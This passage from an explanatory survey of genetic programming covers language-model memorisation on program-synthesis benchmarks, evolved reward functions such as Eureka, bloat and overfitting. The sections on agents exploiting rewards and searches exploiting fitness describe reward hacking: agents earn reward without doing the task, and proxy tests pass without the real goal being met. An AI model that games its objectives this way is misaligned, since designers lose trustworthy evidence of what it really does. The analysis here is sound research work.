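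Held-out cases expose a program that memorises its examples, but they can't detect a correct solution copied from a website, because it works on every input. Separating recall from reasoning requires new problems. Sobania and his co-authors made one by changing several steps of a PSB1 exercise, and Copilot implemented all the changes correctly. Copilot could evidently do more than copy, but one altered exercise isn't enough to determine how much of its score came from memory.

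From descriptions alone, GPT-4o also solved 13 of the 22 PSB2 tasks taken from public websites, but none of the three taken from Helmuth and Kelly's own homework assignments. Three tasks are too few to prove that the source mattered, and there is another explanation for at least one of the failures. On "Mastermind", which asks for the two scores a player receives in the board game, GPT-4o went from 0 successes to 80 when it also saw examples. The description had probably left out a detail, such as which score comes first.

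PushGP also gets help from Helmuth and Kelly's standard setup. For checking a tweet's length, the setup supplies the 140-character limit and the text of the messages for programs to use. For coin changing, it supplies the values 1, 5, 10 and 25. PushGP succeeded 56 times on the tweet task, and GPT-4o succeeded at most 11 times.

Prior exposure makes the comparison unfair as a test of how well each method infers a program from examples, because GP has to find the rule in the examples while the model may only have to recognise the exercise. It doesn't matter to a programmer who just wants working code. Hernandez and colleagues propose giving both methods the same information, number of attempts and computing resources, including those used to train the model. Their study meets the first two conditions in its examples-only comparison, but not the third.

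In the newsletter SIGEvolution (2026), Helmuth and Spector call for benchmarks with larger and more novel problems. They think GP may still have an advantage where examples are easier to supply than a description, or where the solution looks unlike anything people have written. They acknowledge that larger programs are still hard to build with GP.

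## How are reward functions evolved, and how do they go wrong?

A reward function scores an agent that is learning to do a task, whereas an evolved program does the task itself. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to collect a large total. The obvious reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, often gives the agent too little to learn from, so people add rewards for intermediate steps, which they find hard to design. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

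Evolving reward functions takes two levels of scoring. Each candidate reward trains an agent, then a separate fitness function scores what the agent did, and the search keeps the rewards whose agents did well. Every fitness value therefore requires at least one training run.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this arrangement into a definition of the best reward. Take a learning agent, a set of possible rewards, a fitness function F, and a set of environments that occur with known probabilities. Training the agent with a reward r in a random environment produces a history h, which records everything that happened during the agent's lifetime. Then

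```
optimal reward = the r that gives the highest average F(h)
```

The definition doesn't require r to resemble F. The history also includes the agent's learning period, so a reward that speeds up learning has an advantage, and the optimal reward may differ between learning algorithms.

### A reward for drinking when only eating counts

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world, a six-by-six grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary between environments. The agent's fitness goes up by 1 each time it eats. Drinking doesn't increase fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

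The researchers considered rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. They tried all 3,240 combinations on a coarse scale from −1 to 1, giving each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step when it is also thirsty, although the fitness function doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst, and only penalties close to 0.04 helped.

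With unlimited time, a reward for eating should be enough, because Q-learning, the agent's learning algorithm, eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward. But a new agent gets no sign that drinking was useful until it has walked back to the food, and Q-learning passes that information backwards one step at a time. With the thirst penalty, the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks.

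The bottom row of the table looks odd, since the agent earns more for a meal if its thirst returns on the same step. This is probably harmless, because thirst returns at random and the agent can't cause it.

In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only after the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while these were still empty, so they could eat at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

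### Rewards as evolved programs

Trying every possible reward function is feasible when each is defined by four numbers on a coarse scale, but not for much larger search spaces. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) uses PushGP, the stack-based system from the previous section, to evolve the reward function as a program. Each candidate program takes facts about the agent's situation and returns a number. Its fitness is how much agents eat when they learn from it, across many placements of food and water.

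With hunger and thirst as inputs, PushGP found a better reward than the exhaustive search did, because it could use values between the points on the coarse scale. Adding the agent's two coordinates slowed the search for about ten generations, then led to a slightly better reward. Niekum also added two or four random numbers as inputs, which slowed progress relatively little.

There are only 12 ways to place food and water in two of four corners, so a reward that uses coordinates could exploit what those layouts have in common. For instance, it could encourage agents to visit corners, which helps in all 12 layouts but not in a world with food in the middle. Testing on more layouts from the same set would not expose the problem.

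In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) say that searching for reward functions this way should be especially useful when environments vary, when they change during an agent's lifetime, and when lifetimes are short. William Langdon comments on the paper in his genetic programming bibliography that the improvement seems slight in an unchanging world and larger in changing worlds or for short-lived agents. We would expect this if a better reward mainly saves learning time.

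A safer way to save learning time already existed. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that designers can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state a score Φ, and the bonus for moving from one state to another is

```
bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)
```

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long lifetime the bonuses cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so the agent can't gain by chasing them. Niekum gives up this guarantee on purpose. He wants rewards that define a different, easier problem with a closely related solution, and the fitness has to reveal whether the solution really is close enough.

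### Reward weights for robots and games

Robotics researchers have mostly chosen the form of a reward by hand and evolved only the numbers in it. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) does this for a robot that has to reach a destination without hitting anything. The method, AutoRL, first searches for the reward that leads to the most completed journeys, then for the neural network that collects the most of that reward. The second search uses the evolved reward as its fitness, so any flaw in the reward would also influence the choice of network.

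*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust et al., 2019) applied AutoRL to four simulated control tasks. Evolving the rewards worked better than tuning them by hand or tuning the learning algorithm's settings, especially on the hardest task, controlling a humanoid. It also allowed a simpler statement of the true objective, often with better results.

The 2023 survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* calls AutoRL's navigation search relatively inefficient. It also describes two team games, a simulated football match and a first-person video game, in which agents' reward weights evolved during training. The aim was to make each player's short-term rewards agree with the team's eventual result.

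Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched for rewards in the two-paddle video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. Each reward gives 0 or 1 for every step the ball spends in a given region, so there are eight possible rewards. "110", for example, gives 1 unless the ball is behind the agent. After every million steps of training, they dropped the worst reward for each of three goals: scoring points, losing points, and keeping rallies going.

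The winning reward function for scoring was 100, which gives a reward while the ball is behind the opponent. The winner for long rallies was 110. Rallies averaged 187 steps with 110, compared with 155 with a hand-written function that gives a reward until somebody scores. Muszyński and colleagues find 110 surprising, but the more obvious 010 also averaged 187 steps.

### Eureka: a language model rewrites the reward

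Eureka replaces the random changes of GP with a language model, and searches over ordinary Python code instead of a fixed set of weights. Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4, from early 2023, in the following loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, the code that defines what the robot can observe, and some general advice. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. Each one trains a robot in a fast simulator, and a fitness function supplied with the task measures the robot's success.
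3. The program takes the best reward and summarises its training run in text. The summary lists the value of every part of the reward at intervals, along with the fitness.
4. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised rewards. The instructions tell it, for example, to rescale, rewrite or discard any part whose value hardly changed during training.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there have been five rounds.

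For each task, Eureka generates 400 rewards across five independent runs and returns the one with the highest fitness. Each new reward revises a single parent, so there is no crossover.

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks, nine with various robots and 20 with a pair of robot hands. Eureka's abstract reports that its rewards outperformed human experts' on 83% of the tasks. According to the main text, they matched or exceeded the experts' on all nine tasks in the first group and 15 of the 20 in the second. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, with a cap to keep a few extreme results from dominating.

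Both sides had an advantage in the comparison. Researchers had tuned the learning algorithm to suit the human rewards, and Eureka could choose among 400 candidates using the same measure as the final comparison. GPT-4 probably did not just remember the human rewards, because most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively yet did much better.

Ma and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or changed. Removing the summary of the reward's parts lowered the average score on the first group of tasks by 28.6%. Writing 32 rewards at once gave worse results than two rounds of 16, and they conclude that evolution is indispensable. But a normal run produces 80 rewards over five rounds, and they didn't compare that with 80 first attempts. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, although the rewards still matched or beat the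 human ones on most of the first group of tasks.

On several two-handed tasks, starting Eureka's search from the human reward led to better results than either the human reward alone or ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

One of Eureka's demonstrations was a simulated hand that spins a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained with the same reward on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. With either stage alone, it couldn't complete a single turn.

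### When the agent exploits the reward

An agent can collect a large reward without doing what the designer wanted. Singh and colleagues saw this with some of their 3,240 candidate reward functions, which rewarded agents so much for not being thirsty that the agents spent too little time eating.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every step without thirst and an extra 0.2 for every meal. The agent then earns the most by staying at the water and never eating, even though eating while not thirsty has the highest reward, which looks right. A meal takes place at least five steps from the water, and there is a 10% chance that thirst returns. If it does, the agent loses at least 5 before it can drink, so each meal gains 0.2 but loses at least 0.5 on average. At the water, thirst need only last one step, for an average loss of 0.1.

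Experts make this kind of mistake too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts design rewards and found that the experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation. A learning algorithm instead maximises total reward over time, so a reward can rank every situation correctly and still lead to the wrong behaviour.

In a reward search, the outer fitness can be used to filter out bad reward functions. In Singh and colleagues' search, agents that never ate had low fitness, so the search rejected the rewards that led to this behavior.

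This protection covers only what the fitness measures. One of Eureka's published examples, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, includes an "angular velocity penalty" for spinning the object too fast. The penalty starts when the speed passes 0.5 but then shrinks as the speed rises. It subtracts about 0.12 from the reward at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5, so an agent could avoid it by spinning the object faster. If the fitness counts only how often the object reaches its target position, as it does in Eureka's two single-hand tasks, the search does not select for a corrected formula. A person who trusted the variable's name would probably miss the mistake too.

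### When the search exploits the fitness

If the fitness measure is wrong, a search can give a bad reward a high score. In Pong, the winning reward for the goal of losing was 000, which is always zero. An agent trained with this reward learns nothing useful and loses almost every point, presumably because its paddle is rarely in the right place. The reward is the counterpart of a vacuous specification. Its high fitness doesn't show whether a search can find a reward that teaches an agent to lose.

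Reward 000 also won by luck. At the deciding checkpoint, the agent trained on it lost 1,382 points and its last rival lost 1,380. A million steps later, the agents trained on four other rewards were losing more points than the one trained on 000, and 010 had overtaken 110 on rally length. Muszyński and colleagues' claim that their three winners would emerge whatever the order of the search holds only if the search stops when theirs did.

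Some of the success tests in Eureka's benchmark are weak proxies, like the exit codes that misled GenProg. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The test checks only that the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. A reward that teaches the hands to hold the kettle there would get full marks even if no water came out.

Eureka used running speed as the fitness for a simulated humanoid and produced a fast runner with a gait that people didn't like. Ma and colleagues repeated the search with a person's written comments in place of the automatic summary, and with one new reward per round. They then showed 20 students videos of both runners in random order. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, which was a little slower but had a steadier gait. The fitness measured only speed and left out most of what people want from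 a running robot.

REvolve, presented by Rishi Hazra and colleagues in 2025, uses human preferences as the fitness measure. People compare pairs of videos, and the system turns their choices into chess-style ratings of the reward functions. A language model then mutates and recombines the highest-rated ones. This can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as good driving. But people can only judge what the videos show, so they may prefer a robot that only looks careful to one that is careful.

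A reward search can also exploit errors in the simulator. Eureka's main tests all took place in simulation, so they couldn't show whether a robot's success depended on unrealistic physics. In a 2024 follow-up called DrEureka, Ma and others had the language model choose how widely to vary the simulated physics during training, then tested the results on real robots. Varying the physics makes it harder for a robot to rely on one error, but it doesn't help with errors that the variation leaves unchanged.

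### When the reward works only where it evolved

Booth and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a reward can also overfit to the learning algorithm, working well with one algorithm and its settings but badly with others. They found evidence of the same overfitting in rewards that experts had designed by hand, so the problem isn't unique to automatic search, although automatic search can try many more candidates against the same algorithm.

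*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a related problem with rewards learned from human preferences. Researchers usually judge such a reward by how well the agent trained alongside it performs. Some of these rewards fail to train a new agent from scratch, perhaps because the new agent reaches situations that the first one never visited. Eureka is less likely to have this problem because it trains a new agent for every reward it considers. Testing the reward on a new agent matters more for methods that adjust the reward while the agent is learning, as in the two team games.

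The studies differ widely in how they tested their winning rewards:

| Study | What the search chose | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Values for four situations | Random layouts from the same set |
| Niekum | A reward program | Random layouts from the same set |
| Chiang and colleagues | Numbers in a reward | New environments, moving obstacles and a real robot |
| Muszyński and colleagues | One of eight rewards | The same game and learning algorithm |
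| Ma and colleagues | Reward code | Five new training runs on the same task, with the same algorithm |

Chiang and colleagues have the best evidence of transfer to new environments. Their robots trained in small environments where nothing else moved. In new ones, the robots were 23% more successful than comparison methods at following a path and 26% more successful at reaching a destination. They also coped with moving obstacles and with noise in their sensors and motors.

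Ma and colleagues' five new training runs guard against selecting a reward because of one lucky run, but not against selecting a reward that suits only that task or algorithm. They also tried Eureka on a humanoid in a different simulator, where its reward led to a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human-written reward. They ran a new search to get that reward, so the result shows that the search works in both simulators but doesn't test whether a reward evolved in one works in the other.

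A reward that is safe with a weak learner may be unsafe with a stronger one. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found that more capable agents often collected more of a flawed reward while doing worse at the real task. *FARL* (2026), which cites their study, is about automating the design of both the interface and the solver in reinforcement learning. If a search changes the learning algorithm along with the reward, it may find a reward and an algorithm that work well only together, so the reward would need testing with other algorithms.

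## Why do evolved programs grow, and does growth cause overfitting?

In most GP runs, programs stay about the same size for some generations and then start to grow quickly, with little or no gain in fitness. Researchers noticed this bloat in the early 1990s and still disagree about its cause. Bloated programs take longer to run and are harder to read. Many people also expect them to overfit, because a longer program has more room to memorise its training cases. The evidence for this is weak, and acting on that expectation can do harm when the program is a specification.

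### Inactive code in an evolved program

Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved trees on five real datasets with no depth limit, so that bloat could develop freely. One task was to predict slump, which is how far a cone of fresh concrete sags. In one run, the best tree in generation 95 included a subtree multiplied by zero, so deleting it did not change the predictions.

The smaller expression below, with its inactive part marked, has the same kind of waste. It combines two examples that Banzhaf and Bakurov use to explain their method.

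```
(x0 + 0 * (3 * x1)) + (x1 + (x1 + x1))
    ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^
```

The marked part always adds zero. The code on the right affects the output, but it is a long way of writing `3 * x1`. The whole expression uses 13 nodes to compute `x0 + 3 * x1`, which needs only five.

The method finds such code by running a tree on the training cases and recording the output of every subtree. If two subtrees always give the same output, the smaller one can replace the larger. This made the average tree two to three times smaller. A looser version, which also merges subtrees with similar outputs, made trees 10 to 20 times smaller, but the best programs lost most of their accuracy, and the concrete tree was reduced to a single node.

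The active code also grew, but much more slowly. The method compares outputs only on the training cases, so it may count a subtree as inactive when it matters only for other inputs.

### Theories of bloat

One theory is that inactive code protects a program from damage by crossover. If a program has only ten active nodes, every cut hits active code. If it also has 90 inactive nodes, only about one cut in ten does, so its children are more likely to be as fit as it was. The theory requires crossover to do harm more often than good, and Banzhaf and Bakurov cite several studies in which crossover and mutation made programs worse more often than better.

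Their results partly fit the idea that programs grow because extra code protects them from destructive changes. They expected crossover to cause more bloat than mutation, but trees grew larger in the runs with more mutation. They suggest that mutation was more destructive, so programs needed more protection from it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

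Walter Tackett had already found evidence against the theory in 1994, according to *Reassembling Operator Equalisation* (Silva, 2011). He used brood recombination, in which two parents produce several pairs of children and only the best two survive. This makes crossover much less destructive, so programs should need less protection from it, but they grew anyway.

A variant called removal bias depends on the position of inactive code, which tends to be in small subtrees near the leaves of a tree. When crossover replaces one of these subtrees with one of average size, the child is as fit as its parent but longer.

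In "Fitness causes bloat" (1998), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli proposed a different explanation. Once a run stops finding better programs, selection mostly keeps programs that are as good as the current best. Most of these are long, because more long programs than short ones do the same thing.

The grammar for `abs` shows how quickly the number of equivalent versions of a formula increases. It has 26 tests that are always true, such as `2 >= 1`, and 30 that are always false, such as `1 >= 2`. Joining a true test to a formula with "and", or a false one with "or", never changes the formula's meaning, and the test can go on either side. The correct postcondition therefore has at least 112 versions with one extra test, and each of those has longer versions of its own.

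*GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of the field guide by Poli and colleagues, supports the theory with a count of logic circuits made from NAND gates. As the circuits get larger, the share that computes any given function settles at a constant. The total number of circuits grows exponentially with size, so the number that computes each function also grows exponentially.

Tackett also found that programs grew faster under stronger selection, and didn't bloat when selection was independent of fitness. Both results fit Langdon and Poli's theory, but also any other theory in which selection drives growth.

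Crossover bias, from Stephen Dignum, Poli and Langdon, is the newest of the main theories. Suppose two 15-node programs exchange subtrees, one with 14 nodes and the other with one. The children have 2 and 28 nodes, so the average is still 15. Repeated crossover fills the population with tiny programs and leaves a few large ones. The tiny programs are usually useless, so selection removes them and the average size rises. Crossover then makes more tiny programs, and the cycle repeats.

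Both mathematics and experiments support this theory. For example, populations that start with many tiny programs bloat faster than those created in the usual way. But Silva's own experiment, described below, suggests that tiny programs are not the main cause of bloat in every problem.

### The size equation

Crossover is symmetric when the chance of choosing a pair of cut points doesn't depend on which parent comes first. Symmetric crossover removes as many nodes as it inserts, on average, so the expected average program size in the next generation equals the average size of the parents that selection picks. Any theory of bloat has to agree with this equation, which implies that programs can bloat under symmetric crossover only if selection favours larger ones.

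Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, connected this equation to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. If each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, then

```
expected growth = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness
```

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. It is the average of (size − mean size) × (fitness − mean fitness) over all programs in the population. Here is a population of five, with a mean size of 15 and a mean fitness of 3.

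| Size | Fitness | Size − 15 | Fitness − 3 | Product | Fitness after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | −10 | −1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The products add up to 15, so the covariance is 15/5, or 3. Dividing by the mean fitness gives an expected growth of one node per generation. Size and fitness don't have to be closely related for programs to grow. In this population, the largest program is no fitter than one with ten nodes.

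The last column subtracts a penalty of c per node from the fitness. Poli and McPhee's method sets c to the covariance of fitness and size divided by the variance of size, which is 3/50, or 0.06. The penalised fitness then has no covariance with size, so the expected growth is zero.

The penalty also changes which programs become parents. The 25-node program was fitter than the 5-node one, but now ranks below it. The change in size also depends on the selection method, because a tournament uses only the programs' ranking. In tournaments of two, the population would grow by an average of 2.4 nodes without the penalty and shrink by 0.4 with it.

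### What it costs to control size

The simplest way to control growth is to limit a program's depth or number of nodes. Many systems replace a child that exceeds the limit with a copy of its parent. Parents near the limit produce oversized children most often, so they are copied most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Depth limits tend to produce bushy trees, while node limits tend to produce long, stringy ones.

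Giving oversized children a fitness of zero, or trying the crossover again, avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the limit. The field guide suggests estimating the size of the smallest solution and adding 50% to 200%. For the 12-node postcondition of `abs`, that would mean a limit between 18 and 36 nodes, but people rarely know the size of a solution before they find it. A limit can even speed up growth early in a run, because it produces more of the tiny programs that selection rejects.

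Subtracting a penalty per node from a program's fitness is called parsimony pressure. Programs still bloat if the penalty is too small, and if it is too large, the search finds tiny programs that do nothing useful. The right value depends on the problem and changes during a run, so Poli and McPhee recalculate it every generation. In tests on a standard logic problem over 500 generations, average program size followed whatever target they set, including one that rose and fell in a wave. Their method controls average size well, but users still have to choose the target.

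The Tarpeian method randomly picks some of the larger-than-average programs and gives them a fitness of zero without running them. This saves a lot of computation, since large programs are the slowest to run, but it can discard an excellent program. In the table above, the fittest program has 20 nodes, so it would be at risk in every generation. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that the method becomes too aggressive when it rejects a large share of programs. In *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*, Poli (2010) showed how to adjust that share automatically to hold the average size at a chosen value.

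Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of sizes instead of only the average. The version that Silva studied works like this:

1. Sort the population into bins by size, and calculate the average fitness in each bin.
2. Give each bin a number of places in proportion to that average.
3. Create children as usual, and accept each one if its bin has a free place.
4. If the bin is full, accept the child only if it is the best in the bin so far.
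5. If the child is too large for any bin, accept it only if it is the best program of the whole run. In that case, create a new bin for it.

The method controls bloat very well, but it is slow, because the computer has to evaluate many children that it then rejects.

Silva tried to work out why operator equalisation limits bloat. The test problem was to predict how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream, based on 241 features of its molecule. Silva expected the method to work by keeping out tiny, unfit programs and needlessly large ones. If so, combining brood recombination with a flexible depth limit should have had the same effect, but programs still grew much more than with operator equalisation. Brood recombination kept out nearly all the tiny programs but hardly reduced bloat, which suggests that crossover bias was not the main cause here.

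The real reason was that almost every generation happened to contain a few extremely bad programs, which made all the other bins look about equally good, so those bins received about the same number of places. The search therefore kept trying short programs long after it had found better, longer ones. When Silva deliberately gave every bin the same number of places, the programs fitted the training data even better and their average size levelled off at about the same value.

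### Does bloat cause overfitting?

Code that never affects a program's output can't change its error on held-out cases. Inactive code can therefore cause overfitting only indirectly, for example by influencing which programs the search finds or by becoming active on new inputs. Growth in active code is a more plausible cause, but the size of that code is a poor measure of what it does.

Silva's experiment shows that a run can overfit without bloat. The version with equal bins fitted the training data significantly better than all the other methods, but its final predictions on held-out drugs were not significantly better. Its held-out error was lower than the other methods' partway through the run, before overfitting set in. *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting* (2009), an earlier study of the same problem, also found that the method eliminated bloat without making held-out predictions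 worse. Controlling size was still worthwhile because it produced shorter programs of similar quality.

*Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming* (Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva, 2010) responded to such results by defining a separate measure for each of the three properties in its title, and tested the measures on one simple mathematical function and two real problems.

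One measure of bloat divides the percentage growth in average program size since the start of the run by the percentage improvement in average fitness. If programs have tripled in size (200% growth) while their error has halved (a 50% improvement), the ratio is 4.

The overfitting measure is the current program's gap between training error and held-out error, minus the same gap for the program with the best held-out error so far. If that best program has a training error of 10 and a held-out error of 12, its gap is 2. If the current program has errors of 6 and 15, its gap is 9, so the measure is 7. The measure is zero whenever the current program does better on the held-out cases than on the training cases, or has the lowest held-out error so far. Dabhi and Chaudhary point out that the result depends on how the data is divided.

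Functional complexity is how irregular a program's output is, regardless of the length of its code. Vanneschi and colleagues connect the outputs at neighbouring inputs with straight lines, then add up the sizes of the changes in slope. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at evenly spaced inputs lie on one line, so their complexity is 0. Outputs of 0, 3, 0 and 3 have slopes of 3, −3 and 3, so the slope changes by 6 twice and the complexity is 12.

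This measure can rank a smaller program as more complex than a larger one. The bloated 13-node expression is linear in each input, so its complexity is 0. The expression `sin(100 * x)` has only four nodes, but it swings up and down so quickly that it could pass close to many unrelated training points.

Later evidence doesn't strongly support the idea that irregular output, rather than size, is the sign of overfitting. *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) tested the slope measure and another measure of how smooth a function is. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, although the second might help in extreme cases. This makes sense because the true relationship may itself be irregular, in which case a correct program's output would have to change sharply in the same places.

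Researchers are still looking for a better measure. *Data-Informed Model Complexity Metric for Optimizing Symbolic Regression Models* (2025) proposes comparing a program's complexity with the intrinsic dimension of its data, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. For example, a table might have 50 columns that all depend on three underlying quantities. With this comparison, what counts as "too complex" would at least depend on the problem.

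Larger programs sometimes do better on held-out cases. In *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) compared standard grammatical evolution with eight methods meant to reduce overfitting, running each 96 times per problem. One problem was to distinguish a cluster of points from another cluster surrounding it. The standard method produced trees with a median of 11 nodes and a held-out error of 0.055, while one of the other methods produced trees with a median of four nodes and an error of 0.319. On a second problem, the standard method produced trees of about 12 nodes with an error of 0.188, while trees of about three nodes had errors of around 0.27.

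The small trees did badly on the training cases too, so they were underfitting. A boundary around a cluster is roughly a circle, and even a simple formula for a circle, x·x + y·y − r, has nine nodes. The standard method's training error was 0.054, almost the same as its held-out error, so there was hardly any overfitting to prevent. These two problems can't show whether small trees help when overfitting is severe.

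Shortening programs after a run has had mixed results too, since it helped evolved Push programs on held-out cases but not GenProg's patches.

### Size penalties can weaken a specification

A specification often consists of several conditions joined by "and". Each condition rules out some behaviour, so deleting one makes the formula weaker unless the others already imply it. The correct postcondition for `abs` is

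```
result >= 0 and (result == x or result == -x)
```

Deleting `result >= 0` and the "and" reduces the correct formula from 12 nodes to 8. The shorter formula accepts −2 as the absolute value of −2, so its fitness on the original six training pairs drops from 6 to 5. With a penalty of 0.3 per node, the correct formula scores 2.4 and the weaker one 2.6. The weaker formula scores higher at any penalty above 0.25, because the four extra nodes then subtract more than the one point gained by catching the extra fault.

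If the training cases didn't include the invalid pair (−2, −2), deleting the condition wouldn't change the fitness, so even the smallest penalty would favour the weaker formula. Banzhaf and Bakurov's method would also delete the condition, because the full postcondition and the part in brackets would give the same answer on every training case. GAssert's tie-break in favour of short assertions probably weakened one stack method's assertion in the same way.

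Shortening a formula can also make it stronger. For example, deleting `or result == -x` from the postcondition makes it reject the correct answer for every negative input. EvoSpex and GAssert are much less likely to make that mistake, because they prioritize avoiding false alarms on recorded correct runs. They have less protection against missed faults, because shortening can delete a condition that catches a fault absent from the artificial examples. Pressure to be short is therefore more likely to make their specifications too weak than too strong.

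An environment assumption that is missing a condition may allow inputs that make the component fail, and EPIcuRus relies on its model checker to catch this.

Shortening specifications is still useful, because people have to read them and decide whether they are right. A safer method is to delete a condition only when a prover shows that the remaining conditions imply it for every input. This would remove the second `result >= 0` from the 16-node version of the postcondition but keep the first. It wouldn't shorten every formula as much as a penalty would, and a prover may not be able to settle complicated cases. But deleting a condition this way doesn't change the behaviour the specification permits.

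## Which changes to the training evidence reduce overfitting?

Size limits and penalties change which candidates the search favors without changing the training cases. Researchers have also tried changing the cases. Some methods use fewer cases at a time or hold some out, which adds no information. Others add new cases, and their results depend on who or what supplies the correct answers.

### Fewer cases at a time

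Random sampling draws a new subset of the training cases in each generation and computes fitness on that subset alone. A candidate that has memorised the answers to a few cases scores well only while those cases are in use, so selection tends to remove it when the subset changes.

Gonçalves (2016), in *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, tried this on three drug datasets. One task, also used in Silva's experiment, was to predict how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream. The other two were to predict how much of a drug binds to proteins in the blood and what dose is lethal to guinea pigs. Gonçalves used half of each dataset for training and held out the other half.

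When the subset contained at least half of the training cases, programs overfitted much as they did in standard GP. With 5% of the cases (three to nine drugs), they hardly overfitted, and their held-out error was significantly lower than standard GP's on all three problems. Even using a single drug per generation beat standard GP on two of the three problems. The evolved trees were also much smaller.

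A single training case gives the search very little to learn from, so Gonçalves and Silva (2013), in *Balancing Learning and Overfitting in Genetic Programming with Interleaved Sampling*, mixed single-case generations with generations that use all the training data. In the random version, each generation has a fixed probability of using a single case. With that probability set to 75%, this version had significantly lower held-out errors than standard GP on all three problems.

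These runs process less data, so they might end before overfitting begins. Gonçalves checked this by running the 75% version for 800 generations instead of 200, so that it used the full training set about as often as standard GP. It was still significantly better than standard GP on all three problems.

Azad, Medernach and Ryan (2014), in *Efficient approaches to interleaved sampling of training data for symbolic regression*, proposed replacing the single-case generations with random search, or with generations that only make trees smaller. Neither replacement uses any training cases, so the search stops fitting the data during those generations.

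Žegklitz and Pošík found no such benefit. Most of the methods they compared with standard GP used random sampling, a validation set or both, and standard GP was the best or statistically tied for best on all six of their problems. These are the median error rates for diagnosing breast cancer from 30 measurements of cells:

| | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | 0.065 | 0.076 |
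| One random case per generation | 0.318 | 0.310 |
| 60% chance of a single case | 0.313 | 0.295 |

The sampling methods barely learned the training cases, so they replaced slight overfitting with severe underfitting. On another problem, predicting the area burned by forest fires, standard GP did overfit, with a median error of zero on the training cases and 2.1 on the held-out ones. Single-case sampling still did worse, with median errors of 5.1 and 7.0, respectively.

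Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that the benefit depends on the data. The most likely explanation is the number of features. All three medical datasets had more features than training cases (one had 627 features for about 65 drugs), which makes it easy to find a formula that fits by coincidence. The six later problems each had at most 30 features and hundreds of training cases. The two studies also used different kinds of GP, so this explanation needs a direct test.

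### Choosing the winner on validation data

Another option is to split the training cases in two, evolve programs on one part, and return the candidate that does best on the other, the validation set. Žegklitz and Pošík used half of the cases for each. The result was significantly worse than standard GP on two of the six problems and about the same on the other four. They suspect that the split protected against overfitting but left fewer cases to learn from.

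Another experiment added the gap between the errors on the training and validation halves of the data to the fitness function. This method did significantly worse than standard GP on four problems. Once the validation cases affect fitness, they are training cases, and a candidate can close the gap by doing equally badly on both halves.

A search can overfit the validation set even if those cases never affect fitness. Rivero, Fernández-Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Population Subset Selection for the Use of a Validation Dataset*, point out that GP evolves a whole population, whereas other methods train a single model. A run with 500 candidates and 200 generations produces 100,000 programs. If they all guessed at random on ten yes-or-no validation cases, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and about 98 would have a perfect score. With 30 cases, the chance that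 even one does is about 1 in 10,000. Real candidates are related to each other, which reduces the number of independent guesses, but the program chosen for its validation score will still tend to do worse on new cases. Measuring its accuracy without this bias requires a third set of cases that wasn't used to choose it.

### Counterexamples from a solver

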